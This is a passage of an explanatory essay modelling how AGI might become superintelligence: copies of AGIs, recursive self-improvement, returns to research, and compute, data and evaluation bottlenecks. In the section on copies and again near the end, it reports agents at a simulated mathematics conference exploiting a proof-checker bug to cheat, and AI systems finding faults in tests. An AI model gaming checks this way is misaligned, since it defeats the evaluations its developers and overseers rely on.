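The possibility of new methods weakens a common argument against superintelligence, that scaling will soon run out. If it does, companies with enormous data centres and thousands of researchers will have strong reasons to look for something better. And if AGI itself requires a new method, that method will still be new when AGI arrives and may have plenty of easy improvements left.

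### Is a million copies of an average mind a superintelligence?

In the third route, a company that has one AGI makes a million copies of it, runs them so that they think much faster than people do, and has them work together. This requires neither a better model nor a new idea.

The hardware to run a million copies of an AGI may already exist. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's data centres hold about 20 million AI chips. If they were used for nothing else, these chips could run that many copies even if each copy needed 20 chips.

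In the hardest version of the case, each copy is no more capable than the median human but thinks a hundred times faster. A million such copies would do 100 million years of thinking in a year. Google DeepMind's standard for superintelligence is the equivalent of 300,000 years of expert work in about a year, so the copies would have more than 300 times the thinking time required. But even a large amount of average thinking doesn't necessarily produce a discovery.

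How much the copies can achieve depends largely on whether they can learn. A copy running at a hundred times human speed could fit a century of study into one year. If it can turn that study into expertise, it can pass the expertise on to all the others, and they will soon be better than average. Otherwise, a million copies may summarize a problem competently without any of them being able to solve it.

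Genewein and colleagues think it is hard to deny that millions or billions of much faster AGIs would amount to superintelligence, even if each stayed at the human level. The best evidence for this is that human organisations can do things no individual could. A company can design a modern airliner, for example, because it divides the problem among people who know different things. AGIs might work together better than people do. Companies need layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only a few others, whereas an AGI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee.

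Large groups also have coordination problems that small ones don't. A million copies form about 500 billion pairs, so they cannot all keep track of what the others are doing, however fast they communicate. Copies can easily share the work of testing a million possible drugs on a computer, but a long chain of reasoning is hard to split up when each step depends on the last. For such reasoning, one copy running a hundred times faster is much more useful than a hundred copies at normal speed.

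Another issue is that the copies are alike, which also divided people over the imaginary laboratory staffed entirely by Avas. If eleven people each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote will be right about 92% of the time. Copies that always make the same mistakes will be right only 70% of the time, however many of them vote. Giving the copies different instructions or experience should help, but nobody knows how much. In today's groups of AI agents, specialisation is often superficial, and Genewein and colleagues think the gains often come from doing more work in parallel.

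Fast communication can also spread bad ideas. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and other agents began to cheat. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheats. The researchers who ran the experiment thought that giving the objectors that power could have contained the problem. This suggests that a group's rules matter as well as its size, as in human institutions.

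A million fast copies of an average mind would probably be superhuman at work that is easy to divide and check, such as looking for security flaws in software. It is much less clear that they would beat the best human experts at virtually everything, as the definition of superintelligence requires. But a real AGI would be stronger than an average mind, because current systems already far exceed the median human at many tasks, including mathematics and programming. A million copies of such a system would therefore depend much less on their number to outperform the experts.

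### A century of progress in ten years

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a growing population of AI researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, even if AI never sets off a feedback loop in its own software. If the century after 1925 had gone by at that speed, the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

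MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the point at which AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking involved in research, and do about as much of it as all human researchers. Human research effort grows by around 4% a year. AI research effort grows far faster, because developers keep adding chips and finding more efficient ways to run each model. Based on the trends of early 2025, they estimate that it would grow at least 25-fold a year, with computing power growing 2.5-fold and efficiency tenfold.

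Progress would speed up by a smaller factor, because ideas become harder to find and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects and calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year.

In the paper's conservative scenario, the largest training runs stop growing, algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power available to run AI doubles each year. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times over the decade. A later passage gives the increase as ten billion times if scaling halts, but the argument works with the smaller number.

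Doubling the available computing power every year for a decade would multiply it by about a thousand. If computing power per dollar keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, reaching that total would require spending to rise to about 18 times its current level. The conclusion doesn't depend on that increase, because research effort would still rise about 550,000-fold with no growth in spending.

The assumption about duplicated effort matters more. In a simple growth model of the same general kind, with past research effort growing at 4% a year, the increase needed for a century of progress in a decade depends on what happens when the number of researchers doubles:

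| Rise in the output of ideas when researchers double | Growth in research effort needed over the decade |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 900-fold |
| 41% | about 27,000-fold |
| 23% | about 3 million-fold |

A ten-million-fold increase is enough in every row, but only just in the last one. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for needing ten times more effort, because research takes experiments and equipment as well as thinking, and the increase would then fall short in the last row. If copies of one AI duplicate each other's work more than people do, the lower rows may be more realistic.

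The need for experiments is the other obvious weakness. A clinical trial takes months or years, however many researchers are available. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could design better experiments, reuse old data and run simulations. They add that the average pace of progress does not depend on the slowest field, so a great deal of progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for very little in medicine. This is a reasonable way to define an average, but a "century of progress" that consisted mostly of mathematics would change daily life much less than the last century did.

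The starting point also assumes that the AIs already match human researchers as a group, which is more than AGI in the sense of a median human mind. Getting from one to the other could take some time. After that, the pace depends on how fast the AI population grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers. If that population grew fivefold a year, it would match the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about three years and be equivalent to eight billion experts after seven. If it grew 25-fold a year, it would reach the first level in about a year and a half and the second in about three and a half years.

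## AI that does AI research: how the feedback loop works

MacAskill and Moorhouse derive their century of progress from trends that human engineers already sustain. In recursive self-improvement, the remaining route from AGI to superintelligence, AI systems take over that engineering too. Their discoveries make the next AI researchers more numerous or more capable, and those researchers make further discoveries. Genewein and colleagues point out that the "self" describes only the structure of the process. A company whose AI helps design the next AI is already running the loop, even if no program rewrites its own code.

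Good thought it was obvious that such a loop would lead to an explosion. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if AI did every part of AI research, the diminishing returns that Thorstad describes could still slow progress.

### One turn of the loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine that the supply of chips stops growing on the day AI can do all AI research. Any further progress then has to come from software. They use the word for everything except hardware: the design of the neural network, the training algorithm, the training data, the instructions a model receives and the tools around it. One turn of the loop goes like this:

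1. A company runs many copies of its best model as AI researchers.
2. The copies find better software, such as a model that does the same work with half the calculations.
3. The company can now run twice as many copies on the same chips, or spend the saving on a more capable model.
4. The larger or better workforce looks for the next improvement.

The first workforce of AI researchers would probably be large. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected many millions within a few years. At first, though, each copy might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Better software would then reduce the thinking time needed.

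A weak version of the loop already runs inside AI companies. Models write much of the code and help plan experiments, but people still do part of the work in each cycle.

### Better designs, better data and better teams

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI systems can improve their successors and compare each with a way humans became more capable.

**Code and design** correspond to genes. An AI can write a better training algorithm or design a better chip, which changes what the next system could learn under ideal conditions. A developer can change a program in an afternoon, while human genes change over many thousands of years, so such improvements could matter much more for AI than they have for people. In an early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program, scores them with automatic tests, and then builds on the best versions.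 It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly, and better circuits for working chips.

**Data** corresponds to culture. People today have much the same brains as people who lived before writing, but they can start from a textbook. A model can likewise use a lot of computing power to solve a hard problem, producing a proof or program that saves later models the effort. Developers can also train the next model on it. AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi, improved this way. Its basic design stayed the same, but each stronger version played itself, producing better games to learn from.

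**Division of labour** lets a group do more with the same resources. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. A company that starts a million copies of an AGI gets a one-time gain from their number, but if the copies become more efficient by specialising, the savings can pay for more copies, which can specialise further. Genewein and colleagues see arguments both for and against this becoming important for AI.

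However a system improves, it needs to tell improvements from mistakes. AlphaZero could use the rules of the game for this, and AlphaEvolve uses its tests. A model that trains on its own essays about foreign policy has no comparable check and may pass its errors on. Genewein and colleagues think the loop could stall or quickly degenerate for this reason.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

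Eth and Davidson's toy example shows how the loop could work if all AI progress consisted of writing papers. A company's chips can run one AGI, which writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AGIs.

If the next doubling takes six papers, two AGIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AGIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing, because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last while the workforce only doubles.

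Suppose that the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, and the third takes four and a half. Research is still getting harder, but the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If the pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Doublings speed up only if each one takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

Economists express the same thing with *r*, the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. An improvement in a model's capability also counts as a doubling if it is as useful as having twice as many copies of the model.

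Write *S* for software efficiency and *R* for all the research anyone has done so far. In suitable units, the simplest model is:

S = R^r

If *r* is 2, doubling all past research makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, it makes software only about 1.4 times as efficient. The effect on speed follows in three steps:

- To double *S*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, which is about 1.8 times as much if *r* is 1.2 and 2.7 times as much if *r* is 0.7.
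- On a fixed stock of chips, the pace of research is proportional to *S*. At every stage of a doubling, it is therefore twice what it was at the same stage of the previous one.
- Time is the amount of research divided by its pace, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If *r* is above 1, this factor is less than 1 and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows, and if it is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. *r* is unlikely to be exactly 1 by chance, but Eth and Davidson suggest that governments might hold progress near a steady rate by tightening and relaxing limits, as they did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

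Ten doublings would make software 1,024 times as efficient. Suppose the first takes six months, which is roughly how fast Eth and Davidson thought software was already improving in early 2025. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and all ten take about 38 months. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, and all ten take about 27 years.

A small difference in *r* matters this much because it applies again at every doubling. The second doubling takes 5.3 months in one case and 8.1 in the other, a difference few people would notice from outside. The tenth takes about two months in the first case and more than seven years in the second.

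If *r* is 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 55 months. This is physically impossible, so the formula must fail at some point.

### Harder research and cheaper researchers

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper examines Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The paper also reports similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

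The same figures still imply a high *r*, which favors an explosion. Over about 40 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled some 20 times, while the research workforce doubled just over four times. That makes *r* about 5. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's earlier estimates of around 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though both may be too high.

Despite this high *r*, chip progress did not accelerate explosively, because better chips did not produce more chip designers. Companies had to find and train people, and took decades to increase the workforce 18-fold. AI systems that do research are much easier to multiply. On a fixed stock of chips, a company could run 18 times as many copies after software efficiency doubled a little over four times, which would take about two years at six months per doubling.

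A larger research team isn't always faster. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that more researchers help only as far as they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Epoch AI finds this implausible, but still thinks automating research would probably lead to an explosion in technology.

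Even under the standard assumption, extra researchers can be much less useful than the simple formula implies. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) multiply the exponent in the formula by a number *p*, so that each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The simple version sets *p* to 1. Under their middle assumptions, *p* is 0.3, partly because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and partly because they share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. Doubling the number of researchers then speeds up progress by only 23%.

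The table shows how long ten doublings take under each assumption, if the first takes six months and *r* stays constant. The values 0.4 and 3.6 are the ends of Davidson and Houlden's range for *r*.

| r | Twice the researchers, twice the pace (p = 1) | Twice the researchers, 23% faster (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 9,000 years | 30 years |
| 0.7 | 27 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 5 years |
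| 1.2 | 3.1 years | 4.3 years |
| 3.6 | 1.3 years | 2.8 years |

The dividing line is still at 1, but the two sides differ much less in the right-hand column. This is because *r* combines how quickly research gets harder with how much extra researchers help. If extra researchers help less, research must also be getting harder more slowly for *r* to stay the same. The simple formula shows why 1 is the critical value, but it exaggerates how much depends on being just above or below it.

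### How people estimate r

In principle, *r* is easy to estimate. If software efficiency doubles twice while total research doubles once, *r* is 2. Over a period of steady growth, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research.

Eth and Davidson start with Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan within a set of constraints), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Image recognition is probably the best guide to modern AI, because both rely on large neural networks.

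These figures mostly leave out gains in models' capabilities, as opposed to their efficiency, and improvements developers make after the main training run. Allowing for both, Eth and Davidson estimate that *r* is between 1 and 4. They then reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers in the past also had a growing supply of chips for experiments.

Davidson and Houlden set out a similar calculation in more detail:

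| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse between now and about 2030 | 1.2 |

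The final figure is just above 1, and it depends heavily on adjustments that are partly guesswork. The doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, for instance, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without that adjustment, the calculation gives about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden allow for error by letting *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, and conclude that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating at first. This percentage comes almost entirely from their choice of a middle value and a range, so it summarizes their judgment rather than adding evidence.

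Cunningham and colleagues start from language models instead. They take an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and assume that research effort (people and computing power combined) also triples. That gives an *r* of 1. But the estimates they list vary widely. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, *r* is about 0.8, and if they improve tenfold, about 2.1.

Measuring research is no easier, because the number of researchers is a poor guide to how good they are, and companies do not publish how they divide their spending between people and different uses of computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lay above 1, but the ranges also included values below 1, and Ho and Whitfill consider the underlying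 data very imperfect.

A company could learn more by giving some teams extra researchers and others extra computing power, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### How fast and how far

During the first year, the initial jump in speed may matter more than the value of *r*. Davidson and Houlden suppose that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much thinking in total. In their model, the larger number of researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of only 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15.

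Surveys of AI researchers gave broadly similar estimates of the speed-up, from about 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden use a more cautious range of 2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8, because earlier AI systems may already have made some of the easy gains. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting gains in capability. At the middle value, the first doubling after full automation would therefore take about 11 days.

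That makes the six months in the table look very slow. If *p* is 0.3 and the first doubling takes 11 days, ten doublings take about 14 weeks at an *r* of 1.2 and about six months at an *r* of 0.7. Ten doublings equal two and a half years of software progress at the recent rate, so even a loop that is slowing down could produce that much progress in about six months.

The feedback loop would eventually stop, because *r* must reach zero when no better software is possible. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles, until it reaches zero at this limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. If the limit were ten billion times the starting efficiency, or about 33 doublings away, progress would accelerate for only five or six doublings, until software was roughly 50 times as efficient. It would then slow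 down, with most of the possible improvement still to come.

The limit on efficiency is largely a guess. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10,000 times as many calculations as a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning. Even brains are probably not as efficient as learners can be, because people do not live long enough to take in as much information as their brains could use, and even an expert spends only a small part of life studying one subject. Davidson and Houlden put the limit somewhere between a million and ten million billion times the starting efficiency.

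They then ran the model many times with different values for the speed-up, *r* and the limit, and measured the results in years of AI progress at the recent rate. That rate includes gains from both new chips and software. Because they attribute half of recent progress to software, three years of overall progress from software alone would take six years' worth of software improvement at the recent rate.

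| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden warn readers not to trust the exact numbers, and think that 30 years of progress in a single year would require some radically new method. They put the chance of progress faster than the main forecast behind *AI 2027* at about 20%.

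These percentages assume that AI can already do all AI research and that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. They also assume a fixed supply of chips, which makes them conservative in that respect.

Eth and Davidson also argue that an explosion is more likely if AI fully automates research soon, while plenty of easy improvements remain. If human researchers find most of them first, *r* may already be below 1 by the time AI takes over.

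### A loop that is only partly closed

Until AI can do all the research, better software does not raise research effort in proportion. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

- the return to research, which is *r*
- how much more research gets done when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms become more efficient.

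Each link in the feedback loop is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. If the product of these elasticities is above 1, progress accelerates without extra people or chips.

The measure of capability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds roughly 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself when each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its AI research 15% more productive.

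They estimate that the real gain has been about 9% a point since early 2025, even if they accept a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. That report was very probably an exaggeration. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms increases research effort by about half, but research effort would have to roughly double for the loop to sustain itself. The product of the three links is therefore about 0.6, so AI was speeding up its own development but could not have kept the acceleration going alone.

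That estimate dates from September 2026 and averages over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. The average would be the same if the loop had been very weak in 2025 and strong by late 2026, so it could miss a recent jump. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might accelerate progress only briefly. AI will be better at improving some parts of the software than others, and some parts have little room left to improve. For example, a program that already runs at half its theoretical top speed can only become twice as fast. Acceleration may stop once AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding, unless it also learns to find the harder ones.

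An acceleration in AI research also doesn't have to spread to everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. A feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so it could make AI's abilities much more uneven than they are today. The result would be an explosion without superintelligence, at least until the narrow systems discovered better general ways to learn.

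### Loops through chips and money

So far, the chips have stayed fixed, which makes the loop easier to study but leaves out much of what would really happen. AI could also help to design better chips, and companies could use the money it earns to buy more of them. Davidson and three co-authors include both effects in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

In one model, progress in one field of research helps the others, so better chips speed up software research and better software speeds up chip design. The model also includes an economic loop, in which AI raises output and some of the extra output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

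Two feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth separately can do so together. Suppose, as an invented example, that making software 1% better raises the pace of software improvement by 0.7%. Steady percentage growth requires the pace to rise by a full 1%, so software's percentage growth would slow if it relied on this loop alone. Suppose the same is true of chips. If making chips 1% better also raises the pace of software improvement by 0.4%, and better software does the same for chips, then a 1% gain in both raises the pace of both by 1.1%, and their percentage growth accelerates.

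With many fields, the calculation uses a matrix, a table of numbers that shows how strongly progress in each field speeds up every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than 1, as it is in the example (1.1).

The four researchers fitted a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. With full automation of software research and just 5% automation in other fields, it reached a singularity, or infinite growth in the equations, within six years. As with the 55 months at an *r* of 1.2, this is only the point where the equations stop describing the world. The more useful finding is that the simulation needed so little automation outside software to reach it.

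An estimate of *r* below 1 for software is therefore weaker evidence against an explosion than it first appears. The wider loops are slower, because companies have to build factories and power stations, and investors have to fund them. But these loops can run before AI has transformed the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues note that a single company's revenue can provide the money. A better model attracts more customers, whose payments buy the chips to train the next one.

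## What could slow progress, and whether one obstacle blocks every route

All four routes from AGI to superintelligence need things that could run short, such as training data, electricity or time for experiments. Genewein and colleagues list the main obstacles and possible remedies for each, but think it is too early to say which would halt progress for years and which would only slow it. Having several routes helps only if an obstacle that blocks one leaves another open.

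### Running out of data

Developers train language models largely on text that people have written, and people don't write fast enough to meet the growing demand for it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to produce training examples of skills that no person has.

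Models can write their own training data, but if developers train each model on the last one's unchecked output, performance levels off or gets worse. Training works better when the output can be checked, as the rules of the game allowed for AlphaZero. Checks are quick in mathematics and programming, but Chan and colleagues point out that in biology, feedback from the real world may be slow, noisy or expensive. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to make AI's abilities uneven across fields than to stop AI improving.

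Researchers also disagree about how much of the progress credited to algorithms actually comes from improvements in data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most of it does, in which case a data shortage would slow progress in software as well as the growth of models. They also cite a study suggesting that new algorithms mostly help models get more out of the same data, which would make a shortage much less serious. Either way, a shortage would not stop a company from running a million copies of an AGI it had already trained.

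### Money, electricity and chips

Investors, rather than customers, pay most of the leading AI companies' costs, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so further growth in spending on chips depends on what investors expect. Another problem is local opposition, which ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years, but that is less than a tenth of the nearly $1 trillion that companies now invest in AI each year.

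Adding chips may also bring smaller and smaller gains. Thousands of chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, and Genewein and colleagues warn that the chips could spend a growing share of their time moving data instead of calculating.

These limits matter most if progress comes from bigger models or more copies. They matter less if it comes from better algorithms or a new method, because a company can then get more from the chips it has, though finding better algorithms also takes chips.

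### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model. Suppose a company's AI researchers could do a thousand times as much thinking but had no more chips for experiments. Progress might speed up enormously, or most of the researchers might be left waiting to use the chips.

Economists describe the difference with the **elasticity of substitution**, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A delivery company needs one driver for every van, so it can't run more vans per driver when vans get cheaper, and σ is 0. A laundry can wash sheets by hand or by machine. If wages double relative to the price of machines and the laundry responds by using twice as many machines per worker, σ is 1. If it uses four times as many, σ is 2.

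When σ is above 1, a firm can keep raising output by adding only one input. When σ is below 1, the scarce input sets a limit, however plentiful the other becomes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this limit for AI research, assuming that thinking and computing power start out equally important. On that assumption, software would improve this much faster with a fixed supply of chips:

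| σ | With 1,000 times as much thinking | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 13 times | about 100 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |

Estimates for the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI used an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

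Forethought thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research. The manufacturing studies typically cover periods when the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, whereas the amount of AI thinking could grow thousands or millions of times. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. AI researchers can test ideas on small models, catch bugs before a run and stop failing experiments early, whereas a washing-machine factory can't learn much by building tiny washing machines. Forethought considers a limit below ten times implausible. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

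In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers agreed that experiments would hold progress back. They guessed that progress might still be 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how uncertain they were.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. For each one they estimated the number of employees, their pay, the price of computing power and the amount that went to research. They then fitted this equation:

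ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The equation gives a σ of 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises about sixfold. If that is right, chips and people are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion.

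But a small experiment may reveal little about a very large model. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried a version that counts near-frontier experiments instead of total computing power, measuring their number as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments.

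An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose a company has 100 times as much research compute per employee as it had ten years ago, but its largest model also takes 100 times as much compute to train. Measured in chips, the company has shifted heavily from people to computing power, but the number of near-frontier experiments each employee can run hasn't changed. Although chips became cheaper, these experiments became more expensive, and the company kept paying for them, as firms do when they can't replace something they need.

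The data on this point are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later cited an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That puts the ratio of research to training compute at nine to one instead of one to three, although the definitions may differ. Using the wrong ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant over time, but it would if the true ratio changed.

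The higher estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They also showed that if σ is below 1, AI systems doing research could set off a software explosion only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed team of humans could set one off too. They find that fairly implausible.

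### How much small experiments reveal

Much now depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this, finding that developers who kept building larger models gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while those working at small scale gained much less. An important discovery can look modest in a small test, so a company that is short of chips might not recognise it. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team similarly reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

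Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. Forethought's best reply is that algorithms kept improving anyway, which is good evidence against a σ near zero.

Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. This is less convincing, because better algorithms also reduce the compute the largest models need by the same factor. If the company uses the saved compute to build a more capable model, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

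*TasteVal (2026)* tested directly whether thinking can replace experiments. In one set-up, an AI agent running on Claude Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. The agent often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and set rules for abandoning it. It used its computing power 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary agent, at 53% greater total cost. The 95% range for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. Extra thought by one agent is also very different from a workforce of millions.

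Even moderate dependence on computing power could change the outlook for recursive self-improvement. According to a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counting computing power as about two-thirds of the research input cuts *r* roughly threefold, to below 1. Davidson and Houlden had made a smaller cut, from 4 to 1.7, for similar reasons.

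Automation could make research more dependent on chips, because AI systems doing the research would need chips to run on as well as for their experiments. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* guessed that a fivefold cut in computing power would slow human-led progress by a factor of about 2 and fully automated progress by a factor of about 3.5.

Nobody has settled the question. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of the feedback loop, leaves experiments to future research. A shortage of chips for experiments seems more likely to limit the speed-up than to prevent it. Even if the speed-up were capped at six times, one year could still bring six years of software progress, at least until good ideas became harder to find.

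### Judging work that no person can judge

Developers need to know whether a new system is better than the last one, but they already struggle to write tests faster than AI systems master them. Once systems pass the human level, developers can no longer compare a system's answers with an expert's. AI systems under strong pressure to score well also find faults in the tests, like the agents that cheated at the simulated mathematics conference.

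Genewein and colleagues suggest two remedies. AI systems could set problems for each other or compete, which produces plenty of scores but may not measure general ability. Alternatively, developers could judge a system by an open-ended standard, such as its contribution to science. This measures general ability much better, but results arrive slowly and unpredictably.

Mathematics partly avoids the problem, since a computer can check a proof that no person could realistically read. AI might therefore become vastly superhuman at whatever a computer can check while improving slowly at everything else. The difficulty of checking affects every route, because developers need to recognise better models, methods and successors, and even a million copies of an AI would need a way to choose among the answers they propose.

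### Whether AI can form new concepts

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a limit called the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from human writing, which already contains concepts such as force and causality that people worked out by observing the world. Perhaps the models can only recombine these concepts, and their superhuman results come from speed and memory.

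Genewein and colleagues consider a modern language model trained on just as much text, but only text with scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody then could have done it either, and people needed many generations of observation and experiment to get there.

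AI's recent mathematical results don't settle the matter. No human mathematician had been able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a human had stated it in human concepts. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so it is a better counterexample, though people still supplied the rules.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that large groups of AGIs could become superintelligent even if the barrier held for each member. But it isn't obvious why a million copies could form a new concept if no single copy can. AI systems could address the barrier more directly by learning from raw observations and testing their ideas against the world, but their progress would then depend on the speed of physical experiments.

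### Waiting for the physical world

Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects are slow to move, and nobody can simulate a new organism or the weather accurately for long. These limits would slow a feedback loop that depends on better chips, but they hardly affect research on algorithms.

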